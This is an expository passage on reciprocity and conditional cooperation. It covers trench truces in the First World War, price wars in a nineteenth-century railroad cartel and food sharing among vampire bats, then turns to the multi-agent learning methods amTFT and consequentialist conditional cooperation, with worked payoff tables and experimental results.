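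The soldiers also made it clear that they could retaliate. German snipers fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole, and one British officer wrote that his men seldom used rifle grenades because three came back for every one they sent. Returning three for one is harsher than tit-for-tat, and if both sides had done it, a single grenade would have led to 3, then 9, then 27. Axelrod suggested that exchanges died down because the side that started one usually didn't escalate further, and because many shots missed.

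Commanders on both sides wanted constant aggression but could rarely tell whether a soldier was aiming to hit. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled. Gunners shelled the same spot at the same time every day, which looked like fighting to their commanders but was harmless to an enemy who knew the timetable. According to Axelrod, the truces finally ended because of raids, which were attacks on the enemy's trenches by ten to two hundred men. Soldiers could not fake a raid because commanders expected either prisoners or casualties. Each raid also gave the other side a reason to take revenge.

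### Whether the soldiers faced a dilemma

The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes the payoffs. In *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), he argued that shooting was risky whether or not the other side was shooting, so soldiers had no motive to fight until their commanders gave them one. He later concluded in *Methodology as ideology* that the soldiers held their fire simply to reduce their immediate risk. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had raised a similar doubt in her 1986 review of Axelrod's book. The review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, quotes Ashworth's remark that restricting aggression improved the chances of survival.

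Under the usual payoffs, if shooting exposed a soldier to an extra risk worth more than 2 points, he would get less than 3 for shooting at a restrained enemy and less than 0 for shooting at an aggressive one. Holding fire would get him 3 and 0, so it would be best in either case, and the truces would not need a threat of retaliation to sustain them.

The disagreement is partly about who the players are. A battalion might gain from weakening the enemy opposite, but a soldier who fired took the risk himself and shared the benefit with everyone else in his trench. The disagreement is also partly about timing. The main risk Gelman identifies is that the enemy will shoot back at the place the shot came from, and the length of a round determines whether that counts as an immediate harm or as retaliation in the next round.

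Gelman's explanation fits rifle fire better than artillery. Gunners far behind the lines could shell a ration road at little immediate risk. Hay's reason for leaving the road alone was that the enemy would retaliate, which is conditional self-interest whether or not the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The demonstrations by snipers are also hard to explain if the enemy would have held fire anyway. The effect of the raids doesn't favor either account, since both imply that soldiers will fight if their commanders can force them to. Neither account has independent evidence, since Gelman says in a post on Good Authority that he used the same history as Axelrod.

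Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, criticize the model on different grounds, arguing that it leaves out most of what a historian would want to know. Two tit-for-tat players would never break a truce, but breaches were common. The model also doesn't explain why most of the front had no truce. Ashworth attributes this to differences in attitudes and incentives between elite and ordinary units, since truces arose overwhelmingly between ordinary ones. Radical Stroud's *The 1914 Truce in Context* (2014) quotes Ashworth's estimate that live and let live occurred in about a third of British tours of duty in the trenches. Northcott and Alexandrova give his figure as about a quarter of the time.

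A model with mistakes predicts breaches and retaliation, which weakens the point about breaches. The point about the rest of the front is stronger, because ordinary units on both quiet and violent sectors faced the same enemy for days on end. Long contact therefore can't be the whole explanation. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, likewise credits Ashworth's historical research with explaining the truces and thinks the game theory added nothing.

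Neither critique casts doubt on the soldiers' reciprocity. Northcott and Alexandrova even use it against Axelrod, since the soldiers clearly understood the logic of reciprocity without game theory. But self-interest was not the soldiers' only motive. After a salvo interrupted one truce, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod thought the apology went beyond avoiding retaliation, and that long cooperation had made the two sides care about each other. Lafon, in *Christmas Truce*, an encyclopedia entry on the fraternisation of 1914, also describes such contacts as disobedience towards military authority.

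### Price wars in a railroad cartel

Friendship is a less likely explanation for cooperation between companies. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railroads that carried grain and other freight east from Chicago. It operated before the Sherman Act of 1890 banned such agreements, and it left weekly records of prices and quantities. Its prices collapsed and recovered several times.

This is roughly the pattern in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), where firms that can't observe each other's conduct start a temporary price war after a bad signal. But prices could also swing widely in an ordinary competitive market if demand or costs changed enough. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) tests this with the weekly data from 1880 to 1886. Porter estimated demand and costs while allowing the railroads to switch between collusive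 and noncooperative pricing, and rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs could explain the prices and quantities without any switching.

Porter's result is good evidence that the railroads' conduct changed, but the change could have had several causes. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner proposed in 1986 that cartels have the most trouble cooperating when demand is high, because undercutting then brings a larger gain. Suppose δ is 0.6 and two firms use grim trigger. With the usual payoffs, a firm that defects gains 2 points now and loses a discounted 3 points later. If a boom doubles every payoff for one round, the immediate gain rises to 4 while the later loss is still 3, so cooperation fails. The cartel can prevent this by lowering its price during the boom, which reduces the gain from undercutting. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, cooperation breaks down when demand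 is unexpectedly low.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, adapted both theories to the railroads and compared them. He also looked for signs that members had given secret discounts, which would not happen in Green and Porter's equilibrium because nobody cheats in it. His estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter's theory.

Later research found causes of rate cuts outside the simple model. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railroads only when the lakes were free of ice. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* reports that, while the lakes were closed, the number of weeks until they opened helped to explain cuts in the cartel's official rate. Unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms also mattered. There were too few data to repeat the analysis for the months when the lakes were open.

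The seasonal effect makes sense in a repeated game. As the opening approached, the railroads had fewer profitable weeks left to lose, so the threat of a price war weakened. A lower official rate made cheating less tempting. Such a cut is planned in advance and punishes nobody, but in weekly price data it could look like the start of a price war. In *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) therefore added spot and futures prices for grain in Chicago and New York to Porter's model, to separate demand cycles the railroads could foresee from surprises. The cartel also tended to be unstable when lake and canal shipping was unusually cheap for the season.

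Debt is another possible cause of the railroad cartel's breakdowns. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads, which had borrowed heavily, with a cartel of express delivery companies that were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. With a small change, the standard repeated-game model also implies that indebted firms are less likely to keep to an agreement. Comparing only two cartels can't establish that debt caused the breakdowns, because the cartels also differed in other ways.

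Most of these rival accounts still assume selfish firms that weigh a gain now against a loss later. The dispute is about what set off the price wars, and the evidence for Green and Porter's mechanism is only moderate.

### Food sharing among vampire bats

Common vampire bats live entirely on blood and can starve after a few nights without it. A bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Reciprocity is at least feasible for them, because females live in stable groups of 8 to 12 adults and, according to *Social Grooming in Bats*, evidently recognise each other as individuals.

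In 1984 the biologist Gerald Wilkinson reported that wild bats in Costa Rica shared food mainly with relatives and with frequent roostmates. This left kinship as a strong alternative explanation to reciprocity. Helping a relative can spread the helper's own genes even if the relative never helps in return, so two sisters who feed each other will look like reciprocators even if kinship alone explains their behavior.

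Experiments with captive bats made it possible to separate reciprocity from kinship. *Reciprocity*, a review of research on animals, describes how researchers take one bat out of the colony, let it go hungry for a day, return it and record who feeds it. Gerald Carter and Wilkinson did this with 20 bats and reported the results in 2013. How much food a bat had received from another was the best predictor of how much it gave that bat, far better than relatedness. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs that shared food were unrelated. Donors started the sharing more often than recipients did, so hungry bats were not simply pestering others into feeding them.

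A correlation between giving and receiving still does not prove that one depends on the other. Two bats that like to roost together may each feed whichever neighbour is hungry, and their donations will balance without either keeping track. *The smell of hunger*, a study of food sharing in rats, mentions another possibility, generalised reciprocity, in which an animal that has received help from anyone becomes more likely to help others. A stricter test is to stop one bat from giving and see whether its partner then gives less.

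Partner choice is perhaps the most serious alternative to tit-for-tat as an explanation. A player with a choice of partners can put more effort into a better relationship instead of retaliating. Both are forms of conditional self-interest, but they predict different behaviour after a single failure to help. The bats' relationships last for years and don't appear to depend on strict turn-taking. In another experiment, Carter and Wilkinson removed important donors from the colony, and females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years coped better with the loss. Feeding several partners may therefore insure a bat against losing a donor.

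Later experiments followed relationships from the beginning. When Carter and colleagues housed unfamiliar bats together, the bats generally groomed each other before they shared any blood, and grooming in new pairs increased until the first donation. Grooming takes little effort, so it might let a bat test a partner before risking a meal. The selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model has a similar reason to care what sort of partner it has met, though bats presumably don't make that calculation.

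Relationships can also bring benefits other than food. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) describes bats that were kept in captivity for 21 months, then released and tracked with proximity sensors. Bats that had cooperated in captivity were more likely to meet while foraging. If partners are useful in several ways, a bat could gain from keeping one alive even if that partner never returned a meal.

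*Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* describes a colony made up of bats from three sites at least 120 kilometres apart, chosen so that bats from different sites would be strangers and unrelated. After one female died, an unrelated female adopted her pup. The dead mother could not return the favour, so attachment seems to explain the adoption better than an expected reward does. Evolution may still have favoured such attachments because they usually benefit the bats that form them. Together, the studies support a lasting exchange of benefits between unrelated bats better than they support tit-for-tat.

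### What observers have to infer

Even a long record of cooperation is weak evidence of how patient the players were. If the payoffs in a trench were 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lasting truce based on grim trigger would imply a δ of at least 1/2. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, a δ of 1/3 would be enough. Nobody measured the soldiers' payoffs, and a researcher who can adjust both the payoffs and δ can make almost any truce or breakdown fit the theory.

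Biologists have had the same difficulty. In the 1980s Manfred Milinski used tit-for-tat to explain why small fish called sticklebacks approach a predator together to inspect it. Arnold points out that the data needed to confirm or reject this explanation could not be obtained. Birds that join a neighbour in mobbing a predator may be returning a favour, and field experiments with pied flycatchers support this. But a large mob is also safer and more likely to drive the predator away, so joining may have an immediate benefit, much as Gelman thinks holding fire did. The review *Game theory in biology* describes reciprocity in animals as an unsettled question and cites an earlier conclusion that firm evidence of it is rare.

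The cases researchers can study are not a random sample either. A failed attempt at a truce may have left no trace except more casualties, and two bats that never formed a relationship give an observer little to record. Ashworth's estimate is valuable because it also takes account of the parts of the front where no truce held. When cooperation is forbidden, successful cases can also be missing from the record. Soldiers had good reason to keep their truces out of official reports, as American cartels have had since 1890 to avoid keeping records like those of the Joint Executive Committee.

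## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Researchers who build artificial agents set the payoffs and strategies themselves, so they don't have to infer them from behaviour. Their difficulty is extending reciprocity to games more complicated than the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in 2017 with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). An amTFT agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for defecting, then switches between them depending on how its partner behaves.

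### One game against a stranger

The agent plays a single long game with a partner it has never met. Munoz de Cote and Littman's FolkEgal algorithm punishes a departure from the agreed play in the next repetition of the game, but here the game is not repeated, so the agent has to punish and forgive within it. The agent must also work out what counts as defection, because its partner's moves are not labelled as cooperation or defection. In Coins, for example, each player is tempted to take coins of the other's colour, but the only moves are up, down, left and right.

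The usual way to prepare an agent to play with unfamiliar players is self-play, in which agents train by playing copies of themselves or each other. This works well in two-player zero-sum games such as Go, because any equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the minmax payoff. In a social dilemma, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and self-play tends to converge to it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this with pairs of selfish learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners could remember the last round. Each match began as if both had just cooperated, and continued with probability 0.95 after every round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. The learners did not reliably cooperate when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 1.3, 1.5 or 1.9. They did so only when it was 0.5, which is less than the payoff for mutual cooperation,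 so the game was not a dilemma. In evolutionary simulations, a few tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors because they sometimes meet each other, but each learner in a pair only ever plays the other.

### Two policies and a running balance

Building an amTFT agent starts with self-play under two reward schemes. Each agent receives its own rewards in selfish training and the sum of both players' rewards in cooperative training. In Coins, selfish agents learned to grab every coin, while cooperative agents learned to take only coins of their own colour. The amTFT agent later uses the selfish policy as punishment. This punishment need not be hostile, since a trader can punish a dishonest partner by no longer dealing with them.

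During the game, the agent estimates at each step how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this gain the debit:

debit = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C).

Here s is the state, a is the partner's actual action, and a_C is the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. Q is a Q-value, the total future reward the partner can expect after an action if both players cooperate from then on. In Coins, the partner's step towards a coin of the agent's colour produces almost no debit, because a partner that cooperates from the next step on will leave the coin alone. Taking the coin produces a debit of about 1 point.

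The agent can estimate the two Q-values by simulation. It plays out many games from the current state, some starting with the partner's actual action and others with the cooperative one, and compares the partner's average total reward in the two cases. This is accurate if the simulations are long and numerous, but it takes a lot of computation during play.

A neural network that predicts Q-values is faster than simulations, but a small bias in its predictions adds up over hundreds of steps. The network must also be accurate about moves that cooperative players never make, such as taking the partner's coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a usable network for Coins by adding a training stage in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour. This network could maintain cooperation, but less efficiently than simulations could. They used simulations in their main experiments.

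The agent keeps a running total of the debits and cooperates while the total is below a threshold. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent follows the selfish policy for k steps, clears the total and returns to cooperation. It sets k so that the partner loses more from the punishment than α times what the partner gained, where α is greater than 1. A high threshold prevents false alarms when the estimates are imprecise, but it lets a partner keep small gains. A high α makes defection less attractive but false alarms more harmful.

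In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defection gains the partner 2 points and each punishing round costs it 2. If α is 1.5, the punishment must cost more than 3 points, so without discounting k is 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | C | D | D | D | C |
| Agent's move | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Debit | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | – | 0 |
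| Partner's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The partner finishes with 16 points, but would have had 18 by cooperating throughout. Temporary punishment like this can support cooperation in the folk theorem. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, the agent returns to cooperation after the punishment regardless of what the partner does during it.

A partner that always defects can therefore exploit the agent in every third round. The partner averages 2.33 points per round and the agent 0.67, the same as if the agent were a generous tit-for-tat player that forgave a third of defections. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, which would make the exploited rounds increasingly rare.

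### When the partner's best reply is to cooperate

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that under certain conditions the threat works even against a partner that knows exactly how the agent behaves. Let d* be the most that the partner can gain from a single departure in any state. In every state, the value of mutual cooperation to the partner must exceed that of mutual defection by more than d*/δ. The partner then does best by cooperating while the agent cooperates and following the selfish policy while the agent punishes.

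In the running example, cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − δ) more than defecting forever, and d* is 2. The condition is therefore 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, which holds when δ is above 1/2.

The proof treats the partner's choice as a decision problem for one player, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) does for the best reply to tit-for-tat. Against an amTFT agent, the state of this problem is the game's state together with the number of punishing steps left. During a punishment, the selfish policy is the best reply by assumption. During cooperation, one departure gains the partner at most d*, and a long enough punishment lowers their payoff from the next step on by more than d*/δ, which is more than d* when discounted to the present. No single departure therefore benefits the partner, and in a decision problem of this kind, it follows that a series of departures doesn't either.

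An amTFT agent can punish for longer than tit-for-tat's single round, so it needs no more patience from its partner than grim trigger does. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a patient partner, but deterrence takes three rounds at δ = 0.55 and five at δ = 0.51. α must also be at least 1/δ, because the punishment starts one round after the defection. At δ = 0.55, an agent with α = 1.5 would punish for only two rounds, which is too short to deter its partner.

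Besides patience, the theorem assumes that the agent's policies and Q-values are exact. It also assumes that any two cooperative policies work together and divide the total in the same way, even if they come from separate training runs. Finally, it assumes that the selfish policy is the partner's best reply to a punishment of any length. If the selfish policy isn't the best reply, a designer can train another agent to find the best reply and use the result to set k.

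The partner must have enough to lose in every state, so the game can't have a known ending. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games of random length but tested them on games of fixed length to make the scores comparable. The agents saw only the board or the screen, so they couldn't time a defection for the last few steps. A partner that knew the length could have defected then without being punished.

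### Two copies and a mistake

In the theorem, the partner accepts the punishment and doesn't retaliate. A second amTFT agent would retaliate, because it keeps no record of its own offences. Suppose two such agents, A and B, both use k = 2 and punish any debit, and A defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | D (slip) | C | D | D | C | D | D |
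| B's move | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |

B punishes A in rounds 4 and 5. A is still cooperating in round 4, so it counts B's punishment as a defection and punishes B in rounds 5 and 6. B is cooperating again by round 6, so it treats A's defection in that round as a new offence, and the pattern repeats every three rounds. Each agent averages 2 points per round, less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players get when they take turns retaliating.

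With a threshold between 2 and 4, the first slip would go unpunished. But the running total doesn't decay, so a second slip by the same agent would start the feud even if it came hundreds of rounds later. In richer games, the agents recalculate k for each punishment, and the variation may eventually synchronize them again. Contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment for its own slips, avoids this kind of feud.

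### Measuring a reciprocator

Lerer and Peysakhovich used three measures to compare agents. SelfMatch is an agent's payoff when it plays a copy of itself. Safety is its payoff against a selfish partner minus what a selfish agent would get against the same partner, so a negative value is how much the agent loses by trying to cooperate. IncentC is what a partner earns by cooperating with the agent minus what it earns by being selfish. If IncentC is positive, a selfish partner should prefer to cooperate.

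In five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the measures come out as follows:

| | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 15 | −5 | −10 |
| Always-defect | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | −1 | 6 |

Only tit-for-tat gives its partner a reason to cooperate, and it sacrifices just 1 point to a defector.

The experiments used Coins and a version of the video game Pong called the Pong Player's Dilemma. A player who gets the ball past the other gains 1 point, and the other loses 2. Each score lowers the combined total by 1, so the best joint result is for nobody to score. The agents learned from the images on the screen. After 38,000 training games, selfish agents tried to win every point, while cooperative agents hit the ball gently back and forth.

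Peysakhovich and Lerer later repeated the Pong tournament with the same 18 trained pairs. These are the Coins results from the original paper and the Pong results from the repeat:

| Game | Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Coins | Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Pong | Cooperative policy | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
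| Pong | Selfish policy | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |

The payoffs for the cooperative and selfish policies make this form of Pong a prisoner's dilemma. When a selfish player faces a cooperative one, the selfish player gets about 12.3 and the cooperative player about −24.3. Two cooperative players get 0 each, and two selfish players get −5.9 each.

In Coins, amTFT worked as its designers intended. Two copies scored well together, and a partner earned 33 points more by cooperating with amTFT than by being selfish. However, amTFT scored 16 points fewer against a selfish partner than a selfish agent would have.

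The Pong results are weaker. A partner gained 12.3 points by exploiting a purely cooperative agent but lost 2.6 by being selfish against amTFT, so the threat of punishment removed the incentive to be selfish, but only by a small margin. Two amTFT agents also lost 1.6 points each when paired, so they sometimes stopped cooperating, perhaps after false alarms. The original paper's Pong figures are also inconsistent. Its summary gives a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but its full table of match-ups implies −4 and 0. The repeat is closer to the summary on IncentC and to the full table on Safety. Peysakhovich and Lerer's own agent, which judges a partner by results, did about as well in Pong with much less computation.

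### Judging by value instead of by action

The grim-trigger agent in these tests had the same two policies as amTFT, but it responded to its partner's actions themselves rather than to their value. If the partner ever made a move that the agent's cooperative policy would not have made, the agent switched to the selfish policy for the rest of the game.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this would be ordinary grim trigger. In Coins it is a poor test of cooperation, because a player can reach the same square by going left then down or down then left. Two cooperative policies from separate training runs may choose different routes, and a trained policy sometimes makes a slightly odd move. If a cooperative partner makes a harmless move that the agent didn't expect in 1% of steps, the first such move comes after 100 steps on average, and the chance of none in 500 steps is below 1%.

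This explains the agent's scores. It soon defected against nearly everyone, including its own copies, so two copies playing together averaged only 2 points each. Its perfect Safety score is the same as a selfish agent's. A partner that kept cooperating with it earned 59 points less than one that also grabbed coins.

An amTFT agent doesn't mistake a different route for defection, because both routes are worth about the same to the partner and the debit is close to zero. The comparison therefore supports judging by value, but the two agents also differed in forgiveness. The grim-trigger agent never returned to cooperation, and a more forgiving agent that still judged by actions might have done better.

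### Teaching a selfish learner

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether a selfish partner would discover that cooperating increases its own reward, which a tournament against fixed policies can't show. They fixed one player's policy in Coins, called that player the Teacher, and let an untrained selfish agent, the Learner, improve by trial and error.

With a purely cooperative Teacher, the Learner came to take every coin. It did the same with a selfish Teacher, though much more slowly, because a trained selfish player collects coins so quickly that a beginner rarely gets any. With an amTFT Teacher, the Learner came to cooperate. Both players then scored more than two selfish agents would have, so even an owner who cared only about the Teacher's score would have done better to choose amTFT over a selfish agent.

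Forgiveness probably helped. An amTFT agent returns to cooperation after every punishment, unlike the grim-trigger program that Downing's learner met in Axelrod's first tournament. A Learner that begins by grabbing coins therefore has many chances to compare punishment with cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried the test in Pong, but it failed for a technical reason. The punishment for scoring comes long after the point, so the Learner had to give distant rewards a lot of weight, and their training algorithm was unstable under those conditions. The Coins result is good evidence that the incentive can be learned in a small game where offences are rewarded at once, but not that a selfish learner would notice the threat when the punishment comes much later.

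### What the agent has to know

An amTFT agent needs a lot of information. Cooperative training requires the partner's rewards as well as the agent's own, and the agent needs the partner's rewards again during play to estimate debits. It must also see the partner's actions and have an accurate model of the game for simulations. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) object to the reliance on the partner's rewards, which agents often can't observe. They also argue that reciprocity should match a whole range of behaviour instead of choosing between two extremes, that pure cooperation and pure defection may not be well defined, and that planning ahead is less flexible than learning during play.

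Eccles and colleagues' own agents avoid these requirements by learning to match how helpful others are. In Coins, however, they did not reach amTFT's near-perfect cooperation, and Eccles and colleagues concluded that preparing the two policies in advance helps when it is possible. Later methods, including *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), also try to work without the partner's rewards.

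Even with the right information, simulations can mislead the agent. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that long simulations made the debit so noisy that their amTFT agents punished partners who had done nothing wrong. The researchers instead compared only the immediate rewards of the actual and the cooperative action. That is enough in Coins, where taking a coin gives an immediate reward, but it would miss an offence that brings a benefit later, such as hitting the other player in Gathering to have the apples to oneself.

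Their paper is mainly about another assumption, that both designers have the same cooperative outcome in mind. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose between options B and S. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, if both choose S they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. B gives the higher total and S the more equal division, so a reasonable designer could aim for either. If an amTFT agent always chooses one option and its partner always chooses the other, the agent doesn't detect a problem, because the partner gains nothing by differing from it and so the debit never rises.

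In a variant of Coins, Stastny and colleagues found the opposite error. The players could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefited one player more than the other. An agent trained to limit inequality sometimes departed from the plan with the highest total reward, and a partner trained to maximise the total treated this as defection and punished it. On a scale where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result by either standard, two agents with the same aim scored 0.82 or 0.95, depending on the aim. Two agents with different aims scored 0.92 in one arrangement and 0.12 when the aims were swapped between the players.

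The proposed remedy gives an agent several acceptable aims. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another aim on its list, and if so it picks an aim again at random. Making one of the two agents flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a flexible agent accepts the terms of a partner that recognises only one aim, so a selfish designer has a reason to build an inflexible agent and hope that others don't.

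### Whether the agent is selfish

An amTFT agent uses summed rewards to define cooperation, but it doesn't weigh its partner's welfare when deciding whether to punish. It uses the partner's payoffs only to detect a gain and to calculate how long a punishment must last. A designer can also replace the summed reward with one that values equality without changing the rest of the method.

The agent isn't a selfish maximiser either, because it follows its rule even where another rule would earn it a higher reward. Against an unconditional cooperator in Pong, an amTFT agent that cooperates gets about 0, whereas a selfish agent gets 12.3. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem concerns the partner's best reply to amTFT and doesn't show that amTFT is the best choice for its owner.

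Whether a selfish owner should choose amTFT depends on the partners its agent will meet. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and every partner either uses amTFT with k = 2 or always defects. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two amTFT agents earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets an amTFT agent, the defector earns 24.8 and the amTFT agent earns 6.3. The owner then does better with amTFT than with always-defect only if more than 41% of partners use amTFT. The equivalent threshold for tit-for-tat is about 6%.

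Raising α to 4 lengthens the punishment to five rounds and lowers the required share to about 16%. A selfish owner who expects many defectors should therefore prefer a harsher agent, provided false alarms are rare. The case for amTFT is stronger if partners learn, as the Learner did in Coins, because the agent can turn some of them into cooperators.

### More than two players

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* covers only two-player games because they have only one possible culprit and one possible target for punishment. In larger groups, a player may not be able to return a favour directly. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, study cases where A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A. If A stops helping B because D has stopped helping A, the wrong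 player suffers, and ordinary tit-for-tat gives A no way to respond to D.

The test game, Collect, places four agents in separate rooms with coins of different colours. An agent gains 2 points whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour, but loses 1 by collecting a coin of another colour. In the circular version, each room contains only coins of the next agent's colour. If all four agents collect, each gains a net 1 point per coin, but an agent does better if others collect its coins while it collects none.

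Le Gléau and colleagues extended amTFT with a graph that records who can help whom and who is currently doing so. Each agent looks for cycles through which its help could come back to it. It then uses an algorithm for finding the largest flow through a network to decide how much to help each of the others, and lowers its help when less comes back. They compared this with a version of the agent that used tit-for-tat without a graph. These are average points per 100 steps:

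| Agent | Total, pairs | Total, circle | Safety, circle | IncentC, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | 2.1 | −1.0 | −15.5 |
| Tit-for-tat without graph | 64.1 | 5.8 | −1.2 | −18.0 |
| Tit-for-tat with graph | 67.1 | 65.3 | −0.4 | 18.8 |
| Always helpful | 67.8 | 67.8 | −15.2 | −17.8 |

The graph made little difference when the agents could help each other in pairs. In the circle, cooperation almost disappeared without the graph. With it, the agents achieved nearly as much as unconditional helpers and were far harder to exploit.

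Recognising cooperation was the difficult part. In another test in the circle, Le Gléau and colleagues compared agents that were told how much each player was cooperating with agents that had to infer it from play. Having to infer it reduced the total only from 64.9 to 57.9, but it reduced Safety from 0.3 to −14.1 and IncentC from 14.5 to −16.0. The agents that inferred cooperation still helped each other, but they were almost as easy to exploit as agents that helped unconditionally.

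The amount of training also grows quickly with the size of the group, because each agent needs a separate policy for every subset of the group it might help. That is 16 policies for four players and 1,024 for ten. The agents must also see the whole board and every action, which players in many real dilemmas cannot do.

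## Consequentialist conditional cooperation

Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), a simpler rule than amTFT, for dilemmas in which an agent can't see what its partner does. A CCC agent bases its choice only on its own reward so far. It cooperates if that reward is about what it would have received with a cooperative partner, and defects if the reward is much lower.

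They designed a game called Fishery to test this. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and neither can see across. Young fish appear at random on both sides and swim to the other side, maturing on the way. An agent earns 1 point for catching a young fish and 3 for a mature one, so both do better if each lets the young fish go. If one agent catches them anyway, the other sees only that fewer mature fish arrive, which could also be bad luck.

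### A threshold for the agent's own reward

Let ρCC be the agent's long-run average reward per step when both players cooperate, and ρCD its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. The agent cooperates while its average so far is above the threshold

T = (1 − α)ρCC + αρCD,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ρCC is 3 and ρCD is 0. With α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.

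Against a partner that always defects, a CCC agent that starts by cooperating gets 0 in the first round. Its average is then below 2.4, so it defects. It gets 1 in every later round, which never brings its average back up to 2.4, so it keeps defecting. It loses only 1 point in total to the defector, the same as a tit-for-tat player.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. The first is that if the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward for mutual cooperation. The agent may defect for a while after some bad luck, but defecting against a cooperative partner only raises its reward. Its total therefore moves further and further ahead of the threshold, until no plausible run of bad luck could bring it back below, and from then on the agent always cooperates.

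The other guarantee applies when a partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below T for good. The agent then follows its selfish policy permanently. Since the two selfish policies form an equilibrium, the partner can average no more than the payoff from mutual defection, which is less than it would get from cooperating.

A selfish player may dismiss a bad private signal as an error, but a CCC agent doesn't, because its designer has committed it to following the rule whether or not punishing is in its interest at the time.

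### What the guarantees leave open

The guarantees compare full cooperation with defection that pushes the agent below its threshold. A partner can also defect just rarely enough to stay above it. These are the long-run averages in the prisoner's dilemma when α is 0.2 and the partner defects at random in a fixed share of rounds:

| Partner defects in | CCC agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
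| 0% of rounds | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this game, α is the share of rounds in which the partner can defect without any response. The partner does much better by always cooperating than by always defecting, but defecting in one round out of five is the best of the three. A patient partner can't gain this way against a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives less than a third of defections, but that player has to see the partner's moves.

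A related problem is that the agent's average covers the whole game, so a partner can build up credit. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner could defect 250 times in a row before the agent's average fell to 2.4. This doesn't affect the guarantees, because 250 rounds make no difference to an average over an endless game. But for a partner with a discount factor of 0.9, defecting for good is worth slightly more than continuing to cooperate (30.9 points against 30) after just 25 rounds of mutual cooperation.

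Because the agent's average includes all its past rewards, a partner that has defected for longer must also make amends for longer. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which they compare to bringing flowers. In the running example, a partner that has defected for the first ten rounds must cooperate for six rounds while the agent defects. After 100 rounds of defection, it must do so for 55. An agent that counted only recent rewards would forgive faster and be harder to exploit after a long period of cooperation, but its average would be noisier.

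### What the proof assumes

The main assumption is reward ergodicity, which means that for any two policies the long-run average reward doesn't depend on where the game starts. The assumption fails if chance decides at the outset whether the lake will be rich or poor for the whole game. In a poor lake, a CCC agent would mistake even a perfectly cooperative partner for a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that the agent could compare its reward with its partner's, since a poor lake lowers both, but it would then have to see the partner's reward.

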